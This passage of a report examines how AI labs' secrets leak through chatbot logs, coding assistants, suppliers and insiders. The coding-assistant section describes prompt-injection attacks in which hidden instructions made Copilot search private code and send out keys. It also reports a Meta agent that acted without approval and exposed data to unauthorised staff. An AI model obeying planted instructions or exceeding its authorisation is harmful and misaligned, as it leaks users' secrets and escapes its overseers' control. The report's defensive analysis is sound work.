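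The publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants may read the sample under a confidentiality order. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company first removes personal details, passwords and other sensitive information. This process might leave much of a description of a training method intact, as a DLP scan would. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million more logs.

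The table compares OpenAI's account types.

| Account | Normal storage | Use in training | 2025 preservation order | 20 million log sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's settings | Covered | Included |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | Off by default | Covered | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Until deletion or a limit set by the employer, then up to 30 days | Off by default | Not covered | Excluded |
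| API on standard terms | Up to 30 days; longer for some stored files and conversations | Off by default | Covered | Excluded |
| API with ZDR | None after processing, with exceptions | Off by default | Not covered | Excluded |

OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise does not apply to chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. In July 2026 the publishers alleged that the company had built a collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use before the Times sued, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. They asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false", according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

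### Share links, browser extensions and breaches

Users can publish a chat without realising it. ChatGPT let people share a conversation through a link, and a checkbox in the same window made the conversation "discoverable" by search engines. UpGuard reports that thousands of these conversations were appearing in search results in August 2025. They included business strategies and client work, and one contained a senior consultant's full name, age and job description. If the researcher had shared the training notes with a colleague this way, a stranger could have found them with an ordinary search.

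Who can open a shared ChatGPT link depends on the account type. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* describes shared links in that product as a way for teammates to view particular conversations. Such a link could still expose a method if the lab limits which of its own teams may know about it.

A browser extension that reads the open page can copy a researcher's notes before the chatbot provider receives them, and can copy the answer afterwards. The copies go to the extension's publisher under terms separate from the provider's. No chatbot subscription prevents this, and zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't help if the researcher uses the model through a web page.

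Hackers could also steal stored chats from the provider. None of UpGuard's ten incidents involved this, but in one, an attack on a smaller AI company spread to a customer. In April 2026 malware infected Context.ai, which makes an AI plugin. An employee of Vercel, a software company, had earlier given the plugin broad access to Vercel's systems. The attackers used that access to take Vercel customers' environment variables, program settings that often contain passwords and keys, and demanded $2 million.

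The large providers are attractive targets because they hold text from so many organisations. The *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. If they protect customers' chats no better than that, a lab that guards its insights at level 4 loses the extra protection once a researcher pastes those insights into either company's chatbot.

### Meeting recorders and transcription

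Researchers explain many ideas aloud before they write them down. An AI meeting recorder turns that speech into text that people can search and forward. It typically joins a video call as another participant and sends the audio to its maker's servers. No document leaves the researcher's laptop, so software that scans files has nothing to inspect. If an outside guest brings the recorder, it may not run on any of the company's devices.

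In September 2024, an Otter.ai recorder stayed on a call after a founder had pitched to a venture capital firm and left. It recorded the investors' private discussion of him and emailed the full transcript to everyone invited, including the founder. The investors apologised, but the deal fell through. UpGuard also reports that a lawsuit filed against Otter.ai in 2025 alleges that its tools recorded people without their consent. In a lab, the same fault could send a visiting academic a transcript of the research discussion that followed their talk.

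A provider can transcribe audio without keeping the recording or the text. OpenAI's developer terms list no retention of either for its standard transcription service, even without a zero data retention agreement, though its service for live voice conversations keeps the usual 30-day logs. A recorder company that builds on such a service still has to store the transcript to offer it to users, so the lab needs to check both companies' terms. If an employee then pastes the transcript into a chatbot for a summary, the chatbot's provider holds another copy.

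### Whether pasted secrets resurface in answers

Employers often warn staff that a chatbot may repeat their secrets to other people. This could happen to the researcher's notes only if the provider included them in training, the model learned their specific content, and another user asked a question that brought it out. That user would also need to recognise the answer as valuable.

Models sometimes reproduce their training text, and Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI added a filter to block the repetition of protected books and news articles. But the Times case is poor evidence that text pasted once will resurface, because a news article may appear on many websites, and so many times in the training data, while private notes may appear only once.

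The usual evidence for the claim comes from Amazon. In 2023 one of its lawyers warned staff on an internal Slack channel that ChatGPT's output had "already" started to closely resemble internal material. UpGuard presents this as a leak that the legal team caught, but it doesn't compare ChatGPT's output with Amazon's code. Programmers who solve the same problem often write similar code, and the model behind ChatGPT at that time had learned mostly from text written before late 2021. None of UpGuard's other nine incidents involves a secret passing from one user to another through a model's answer.

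Such a leak would be hard to notice. A model could learn a training method and later suggest it in different words, and neither the lab nor the user would know where it came from. Privacy filters would probably not help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a tool that finds details such as names and bank account numbers, not technical ideas.

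On present evidence, storage is a greater danger than training. The provider has an exact copy of the text as soon as the researcher submits it, and anyone who gains access to that copy can read it without having to extract it from a model. Contractors, search engine users and opposing lawyers have all obtained other people's stored chats. Turning off training on a personal account therefore prevents only the less likely kind of leak, because the researcher's notes remain in the chat history.

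## Coding assistants and agents with access to the codebase

A coding assistant selects most of the text it sends to a model, whereas a chatbot user decides what to paste. Products such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run in a programmer's editor or command line, read files in the project and send parts of them to a model, usually on another company's servers. The more independent ones, which vendors call agents, can work through a long task alone, changing files and running programs. At an AI lab, the project files may include the training code, so an assistant can send algorithmic insights outside the lab as working code.

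### How an assistant gathers context

When a researcher at a lab asks an assistant why a training run became unstable, the assistant has to find the relevant parts of the lab's code and add them to the prompt, because the model doesn't otherwise have access to that code. Programmers call this material the context.

Some assistants first index the repository, which holds a project's files and their earlier versions. According to Cursor's *Codebase Indexing*, the program splits the code into small pieces on the programmer's machine and sends them to a server. The server turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Cursor keeps the embedding with the file's path and line numbers, and discards the code after the request. The path alone can reveal an unannounced project if a folder is named after it. Users can turn indexing off.

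When the researcher asks the question, Cursor converts it into an embedding too, and a database finds the closest pieces of code. Cursor then reads those pieces from the researcher's machine, as Bito's *How Cursor's codebase indexing works* explains. Other assistants skip the index and search the files directly. In both designs, the model can request more files. The training script may mention a settings file, which may point to a log of results, and the assistant includes each file it opens in its next message to the model.

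That message may pass through several companies. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, requests go through Cursor's servers even when customers use their own API key with a model provider, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there. The prompt may then go to the company whose model the user selected.

An agent can also run commands, and it sends their output back to the model. A failed test might print an access key along with the error. The agent can also fetch results from other services the lab has connected it to, such as a database of experiments.

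| Step | What can leave the lab | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | All indexed code in small pieces, with file paths | The assistant's vendor |
| Opening files | Code, settings and any credentials in them | The vendor and the model's provider |
| Running commands | Printed output, such as training logs, error messages and access keys | The vendor and the model's provider |
| Calling connected services | Search terms on the way out; documents and experiment results on the way back | The connected service, then the vendor and the model's provider |

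The researcher sees an answer and perhaps a list of the files the assistant opened. Few users see the full messages, which the software encrypts before sending. To check them, someone has to intercept the assistant's traffic.

### When the vendor receives more than the user expects

In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab captured the traffic sent by Grok Build, the coding assistant from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes the tests, which used fake passwords and files with unique markers so that anything in the captured traffic could be matched to a file.

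Grok Build sent data through two channels. One carried the files the agent opened, including a password file, with the passwords unmasked. The other uploaded the whole repository. In one test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing, but Grok Build still sent xAI a bundle from which cereblab could rebuild the project's 47 files and its history. The bundle included a file cereblab had planted to check whether unread files were uploaded. A test on a second project gave the same result.

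In the largest test, on 12 gigabytes of random files, the storage channel had carried about 5.5 gigabytes when cereblab stopped the capture, while the exchange with the model took about 0.2 megabytes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) presented a ratio of roughly this size as the excess over what the coding task needed. The ratio depends on how much material cereblab put in the folder, so it doesn't show how large the excess would be in a normal project. The finding that the upload didn't depend on the task is more useful.

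For an AI lab, the history could be the most damaging part. It may contain abandoned experiments and earlier versions of a method, which would show a competitor what failed as well as what worked. It can also contain passwords that an engineer has deleted from the current files. Weights were probably less exposed, because xAI's server settings listed a limit of one gibibyte per file, far below the size of a large model, and engineers rarely keep weights in a code repository.

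Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, because that setting controls training. xAI later directed users to a privacy command, but cereblab found that it affects how long xAI keeps the data and doesn't stop the upload. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

On 13 July xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, without updating the program. According to The Hacker News (2026), a later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn uploads back on the same way. A lab therefore can't rely on inspecting an assistant once.

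Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded, and xAI said it had never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Cereblab did not show that xAI trained on the code or that its staff read it. Uploading a copy of the repository was not typical of coding assistants. In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex did not do this, though both send the files they open. Over months of work, an ordinary assistant can still send its vendor a lot of code this way.

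### When hostile text directs the assistant

A model receives the user's request and the contents of files as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions where an assistant will read them, such as in a web page or a public software project.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a June 2025 case involving GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub, where many companies store their code. A researcher at the company hid instructions in a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot about the change, Copilot followed the instructions, searched that user's private repositories and sent what it found to the researcher without any sign to the user. The researcher obtained a description of an unfixed security flaw this way, and also had Copilot search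 the code for cloud access keys and send him the result. An AI lab's notes on prompts that defeat its safeguards would be a similar target.

OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classes the case as an incident that led directly to harm, but Legit Security's account describes a demonstration and reports no theft by anyone else. GitHub had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025. It removed a display feature that the researcher had used to extract data. The fix did not require making Copilot better at recognising hostile instructions, which is a much harder problem.

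Tighter permissions for Copilot would not have prevented the leak either. It had the same access as the person using it, so the attacker gained whatever that person could read. The best target at a lab would be a senior researcher who works on several projects. An agent that can run commands and reach the internet also has many more ways to send data out than a chat window.

Researchers have continued to find similar weaknesses. Akamai describes a 2026 demonstration in which LayerX altered a project's instruction file, which tells the assistant how to behave. The change made the assistant take unauthorised actions while the work looked normal. An engineer could bring in such a file by downloading a stranger's project. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) records another flaw in Copilot, caused by an insecure default setting, that let outsiders obtain information. Nobody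 is known to have exploited it.

### When an internal assistant reveals one team's secrets to another

RAND proposes a rule against assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. A lab that runs its own model on its own machines avoids relying on an outside vendor, but the assistant can still leak secrets inside the company. This matters if the lab uses compartments, which restrict each body of secrets to named people and systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this problem as "Autocomplete and code assistant leakage".

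A lab might have ten teams of 20 people, each with its own compartment. Its assistant serves everyone, so the lab gives it an account that can read all ten compartments. A researcher cleared only for compartment 3 asks the assistant how to stop a training run from becoming unstable. The best match is a fix that another team keeps in compartment 7. The system checks only the assistant's permissions, so it returns the file, and the assistant explains the fix to the researcher.

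Every check passed because the system tested the assistant's permissions instead of those of the person asking. The log records only that the assistant opened a file it was allowed to open. In effect, 200 people can now read compartment 7, up from 20. Counting each person once for every compartment they can learn from, the total across the lab has risen from 200 to 2,000.

If the system checks the user's permissions as well, the assistant may use only the material that both can read:

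{1, 2, …, 10} ∩ {3} = {3}

The search then returns nothing from compartment 7. The check has to happen before any text reaches the model. Instructing the model to keep compartment 7 secret is a weaker safeguard, because the fix would already be in the prompt. The researcher might persuade the model to reveal the fix, or the model might write it into the researcher's code without saying where it came from.

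The Agent Stack's *The Data Agent Stack* describes two ways to build such a check. The assistant can use the user's own credentials, so that every database treats its requests as the user's, or it can keep its own account while a separate program checks each operation against the user's rights. With the user's credentials, a fault in the assistant exposes only what the user could already open. With a separate account, a fault in the checking program could expose everything the assistant can reach.

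OpenAI's internal data assistant raises this problem on a large scale. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how staff use it to ask questions about the company's data. It covers about 70,000 datasets, and Tang told VentureBeat that although the team introduced it one department at a time, "at some point it's all in the same database". According to The Agent Stack, users can query only the tables they already have permission to see. ZenML's *Building an AI Data Agent for Enterprise-Scale Analytics* adds that the system stores material from Slack, Google Docs and Notion with its access permissions, and checks those permissions at each search. These accounts describe the system's design, which is weaker evidence than a test of how it performs.

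The same tool saves corrections and discoveries for later use. In any assistant with such a memory, a note drawn from a restricted document needs the same restrictions as the document. Shared indexes also need access restrictions. Cursor can speed up indexing for a new user by reusing a teammate's index. *Securely indexing large codebases* describes a check, called content proofs, meant to keep this from exposing files the new user doesn't have.

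Access checks during a search cannot protect code that a model has already learned. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reports that Google wants models for its internal programming, which requires training them on its own code. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Meta has asked thousands of engineers to use its in-house assistant, MetaCode, and to supply code changes to improve its models. If the fix from compartment 7 were in the training data, the model could reveal it even if the search withheld the file. The lab would have to leave restricted code out of the training data or limit the model to people cleared for all the code it was trained on.

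User-level checks are also only as strict as the permissions they enforce. If every researcher can read the whole repository, the checks withhold nothing from them, and the assistant makes other teams' work much easier to find.

There is little public evidence of how often internal assistants leak in this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two examples, and neither shows a leak between teams. One is CamoLeak, in which Copilot had no more access than its user. The other is a 2021 experiment in which researchers planted files in training data so that autocomplete tools would suggest insecure code.

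The closest real case happened at Meta in March 2026. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that an internal agent acted without approval and exposed company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to access it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Companies have little reason to announce leaks that stay internal, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence of how common such leaks are.

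### Assistants made by competitors

Most companies can treat the maker of a coding assistant as an ordinary supplier, but for an AI lab, the best assistants often come from competitors, who would gain more than anyone from reading its training code.

Google bars most employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). Staff can request an exception for a business reason. Three former employees said that some teams at Google DeepMind, including people working on Gemini, use Claude Code. These teams may well have had permission, so their use doesn't show that anyone broke the rule, but it does suggest that Google accepted some security risk on one of its most valuable projects in return for a better tool. Engineers who tried Google's own assistants often ran into limits on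 computing capacity.

Amazon, which also develops AI models, required teams to get formal approval before using outside assistants on production code, and engineers complained, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Orosz (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that by May 2026 Amazon was allowing engineers to use Claude Code and Codex.

The best-documented case of staff depending on a rival's assistant is xAI. In January 2026, the journalist Kylie Robison reported that xAI's developers had been using Claude through Cursor and that Anthropic had cut them off. She quoted a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff to expect "a hit on productivity". VentureBeat's coverage and Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* both relied on her report, so neither is independent confirmation.

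Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cited people who said that some xAI staff used Claude for coding instead of Grok. Six people involved in the work told The Information that xAI had kept trying to use Anthropic's technology after losing access. Engineers kept using it through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. The sources are unnamed, but the accounts agree that xAI staff used Anthropic's technology.

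If they are right, the cut-off moved xAI's engineers from a business product to unapproved tools. Personal accounts would have given xAI less control over its code, and an intermediary would have let another outside company read it. A lab that bans a rival's assistant without offering a good substitute could cause the same shift.

Most of these disputes are about what a lab takes from its rival rather than the information the rival gains about the lab. The Decoder reports that xAI trained its coding models on Claude's answers, a form of distillation. Earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude over suspected breaches of its terms. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code.

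Meta's rules have a similar purpose. Internal guidelines seen by The Information in June 2026 restricted the use of Claude Code and Codex in one engineering division, and a memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into Meta's training data. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) explains that Meta was using these tools while building MetaCode to replace them, so it risked accidentally copying its suppliers.

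There is little evidence about labs' use of rivals' coding assistants, and most of it comes from unnamed staff and leaked memos. It includes no known case of a competitor learning a lab's secret this way, but such a case would be hard to detect because the vendor receives the code legitimately and the lab cannot see who reads it afterwards.

A neutral vendor can later become part of a rival. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Verdict (2026). A lab whose engineers used Cursor in July and kept using it was sending code to a sister company of xAI a month later. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) reported that xAI's general counsel had told staff in May to limit their contact with Cursor employees, but that restriction may not outlast the purchase.

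Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Its contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. A lab that uses an outside vendor's coding assistant could ask for the same right, and for the vendor to delete any code and embeddings it still holds.

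## Contractors, suppliers and accidental publication

Besides coding assistants, AI labs share data with companies they pay to produce training data, test models and measure traffic on their websites. Hackers can break into one of these suppliers and take whatever the lab has given it. A contractor can misuse or share the access that came with the job. A lab can also accidentally publish an internal file through a wrong setting or a faulty software release.

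Five incidents of these kinds involving OpenAI or Anthropic became public between November 2025 and April 2026. No public account links any of them to a loss of model weights.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | How long it lasted | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and account details of OpenAI customers | Unknown; the attacker exported a copy | Mixpanel |
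| Anthropic's draft announcements, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft about the Mythos model | Start unknown; closed on 26 March | Two outside researchers and *Fortune* |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | About 512,000 lines of source code | Others copied it within hours | An outside researcher |
| Mercor, spring 2026 | Contractors' personal data; possibly labs' training data and project details | Unknown | Unclear; an extortion gang claimed the theft |
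| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | From the day of its announcement until at least 21 April | Bloomberg, from an unnamed source |

### Breaches at suppliers

Mixpanel recorded how visitors used the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. On 8 November 2025 it detected a campaign of text messages meant to trick its staff into revealing their login details, according to heise online's *OpenAI reports data theft at web analytics service provider Mixpanel*. The next day it learned that an attacker had exported a dataset.

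OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the dataset stolen from Mixpanel included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but no chats, API requests, passwords or keys. OpenAI received a copy of the dataset on 25 November, 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the theft, and then stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI lost no technical secrets, but the attacker got a list of its customers with enough detail to write convincing fake emails to them.

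Mercor held more valuable material. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data for improving AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the security company Halborn, the attack on Mercor began when hackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used that access to put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. Mercor used LiteLLM, and the code collected credentials for Mercor's systems. A lab that carefully checked Mercor's own defences would probably not have learned anything about Trivy.

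Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that Mercor had confirmed the breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

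It is less clear what the labs lost. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the exposed material may include the training methods behind leading models. Nolan attributed the similar claim about customers' datasets and secret projects to unconfirmed reports, and a gang seeking a ransom has reason to exaggerate. Even so, Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

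A rival could learn a lot from such a contractor's files even if they contained no code. The tasks a lab sets for experts show which abilities it is trying to improve, and the marking instructions show what it considers a good answer. Patel and Han's results on training data suggest that this know-how is worth stealing. Because Mercor works for several competing labs, one break-in could expose all of them.

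The data stolen in the Mercor breach reportedly included screenshots from contractors' computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), which is an AI-generated summary. It lists at least seven class-action lawsuits. The lawsuits concern privacy, but the screenshots may also show the work the contractors were doing.

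### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

The Mercor breach seems to have contributed to a second incident within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and limited access to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen.

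Longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explain how the group gained access. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The Mercor data had revealed the format of the online addresses Anthropic used for earlier models, and the group used it to guess the address of Mythos. If this account is right, the contractor's permission also worked on a model outside their assignment, and only the secrecy of its address had kept them out. The same person said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models too.

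Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group would have been hard to detect because it avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked for things like simple websites.

The headline *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is misleading, because the group used the model on a server and nobody has reported that they copied it. Anthropic could end their access by closing an account, but it could not stop people from using stolen weights that way. Until the account is closed, such users can use abilities that the lab meant to restrict, or collect answers for distillation.

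David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people had access and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 100 people, it would be under 10%. Lindner also said that China must already have obtained access, but his only evidence was how easily this group got in.

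### Files that Anthropic published by mistake

Anthropic prepared its web pages in a content management system, which stored drafts and images alongside published material. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and people could retrieve files without logging in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were publicly accessible. Many appeared to be unused images, such as logos and banners. Anthropic closed the system to outsiders on 26 March, the day *Fortune* told it about the problem, and blamed human error in the configuration.

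The most important file was a draft announcement of Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each located the material. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and said Anthropic would offer it first to people who defend software. Competitors therefore learned 12 days early about a new and more expensive class of model, and about Anthropic's private assessment of its dangers. The draft contained no method for building such a model, and most of the information lost its value once Anthropic announced Mythos.

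The Claude Code leak, five days later, gave competitors something they could study for longer. Companies usually distribute this kind of program in a compressed, hard-to-read form. A source map is a debugging file that translates it back into the original code. Trend Micro explains that the tool Anthropic used to package Claude Code generates full source maps by default, and the project's list of files to leave out did not cover them. Anthropic therefore published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public site for sharing software, with a 59.8-megabyte source map.

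Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X. Other people copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* dates the faulty release to 30 March, so Shou probably found the file within about a day. Anthropic withdrew the release promptly, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

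The code covered the software around the model, which gives Claude instructions for using other programs and restricts what it may do. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from this layer, so Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak could help a competitor improve its own assistant. Paz told her that the code might also reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help a skilled attacker get around its safeguards. Criminals also used people's interest in the code to lure victims.

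In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It seems to count as a breach by Verizon's definition, however, because outsiders obtained the code. Human error is also an incomplete explanation, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in February 2025. Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this. If the checks ran as usual, they did not stop a mistake the company had made before.

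In both March incidents, the software would publish the files unless a staff member took an extra step to keep them secret. Neither incident required an attacker. In a report on the drafts, Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make exposed files much easier to find, since they can write programs that search a whole collection and recognise patterns in its file names.

### How one exposed credential can open much larger secrets

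Publishing a single line containing a password or access key can expose far larger files. In 2025 Wiz, a company that sells cloud security products, searched GitHub for credentials leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, excluding a few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found confirmed leaks at 65% of the companies searched.

Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners often miss:

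- earlier versions of files, where a key can remain after someone deletes it from the current one
- copies of projects, including deleted copies
- logs of automated tasks, and short snippets of code that programmers share
- the personal projects of employees and other contributors

Wiz identified many of these people through their followers, their usernames and their contributions to company projects. It also searched for keys in the formats that newer AI services use. One company with no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub had still leaked a credential. Wiz found no leaks at another company, which had 60 public projects, and this suggests that companies can prevent such leaks.

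Wiz's introduction gives the 65% as a share of 50 companies, but that would be 32.5 companies. SecurityWeek correctly describes it as a share of the firms with a GitHub footprint. The figure is also not a rate for frontier labs, because the list includes Anthropic but also companies that don't develop leading models, and Wiz names only two of the companies with leaks, LangChain and ElevenLabs. Wiz counted a company if it had leaked a single working key, however little that key gave access to. Wiz benefits from a high number, though both named companies fixed the leaks it reported to them.

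In the most serious example, at a company Wiz doesn't name, a deleted copy of a project contained an access token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training experiments, which exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz does not report that anyone else used the keys. The case shows how someone could take a company's unpublished weights without breaking into its own systems.

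An attack on Cursor in October 2026 went through several credentials in turn. Cursor used a company called Fireworks AI to run models and had given it a key to some shared storage. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, and David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describe the steps:

1. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks. The key allowed its holder to read the storage but not to change anything in it.
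2. The storage contained records of coding agents at work, and some of those records included unmasked credentials.
3. The attacker used these to enter some of Cursor's internal services, where the exposed data included another credential.
4. With that credential, the attacker could replace files in the marketplace from which Cursor's users download extensions.
5. On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. They tried to install a hidden remote login on each user's computer.

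Up to 5,000 users may have received the altered extension in the 11 hours before Cursor removed it. Mistakes in the malicious code and its lack of administrator rights stopped the remote login on most machines. If it had worked on an AI lab engineer's laptop, the attacker could have tried to reach anything that engineer had access to. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the attackers also accessed customer data.

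In October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, it announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David reported that the incomplete models were model weights. However, the reports don't name the models' owners or establish that the attacker copied the models, and an incomplete set of weights may not run.

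The attackers who broke into Fireworks in early October probably weren't looking for weights. Fireworks linked the intrusion to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second intrusion that month, which came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Suppliers that store or run models are the most likely to hold weights, and hackers have also broken into another of them, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported a July intrusion that reached internal datasets and several credentials.

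Such an intrusion may be hard for a customer to notice. David reports that the ride-hailing company Uber received no alerts when an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data. Customers therefore depend on the supplier to warn them, and can't cancel a stolen key until they know about the theft. Fireworks told Uber three days after discovering the first intrusion. On 2 November, nine days after the second, it told Notion, a software company whose customers' AI chats were in the exposed data.

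First statements about the extent of a breach also deserve some caution. Fireworks had to revise its account after a month, and OpenAI added some ChatGPT users to its description of the Mixpanel incident three weeks after publishing it. Anthropic was still investigating the unauthorised use of Mythos when it said that the use had not affected its own systems.

### Comparison with other industries

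In Verizon's 2026 report, 48% of breaches across all industries involved a third party. Three of the five lab cases (Mixpanel, Mercor and Mythos) also did, or four if the external system that held Anthropic's drafts counts. Five cases are too few to show that labs depend on suppliers' security more than other companies do, but they give no reason to think labs depend on it less. Like IBM's figure for shadow AI, Verizon's 48% is a share of breaches, not of companies.

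Publicly known cases probably underrepresent the incidents that labs and contractors can keep private. Outsiders found both of Anthropic's publishing errors, but a lab that notices such an error first can correct it quietly. Mixpanel and Mercor held personal data, which breach-notification laws cover. If hackers took only a lab's training instructions from a contractor, the contractor might tell the lab and nobody else.

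## Employees who copy files on purpose

An employee who steals files usually has permission to open them, so the theft at first looks like ordinary work. Three cases since 2022 show how this can happen at AI companies. A jury found a Google engineer guilty of theft, while the other two cases are accusations by xAI and OpenAI against their own former employees. All three people were joining or founding another business, unlike staff whom a lab dismisses for sharing information with a safety group.

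### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. His work on the software that runs its AI data centres gave him access to confidential files about their chips, machines and networks. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 such files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the chips Google designs for AI and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A thief would still need the chips, but could learn from these files how Google trains very large models.

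A Chinese start-up called Rongshu was recruiting Ding at about the same time. Its chief executive began emailing him on 13 June 2022 about becoming chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. A document that Ding sent to a Zhisuan chat group cited the company's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

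Google had many of the usual defences, but none of them stopped a year of uploads. The indictment lists DLP software, logs of file transfers, and limits on who could open the most sensitive files. Prosecutors had a reason to make these measures sound thorough, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.

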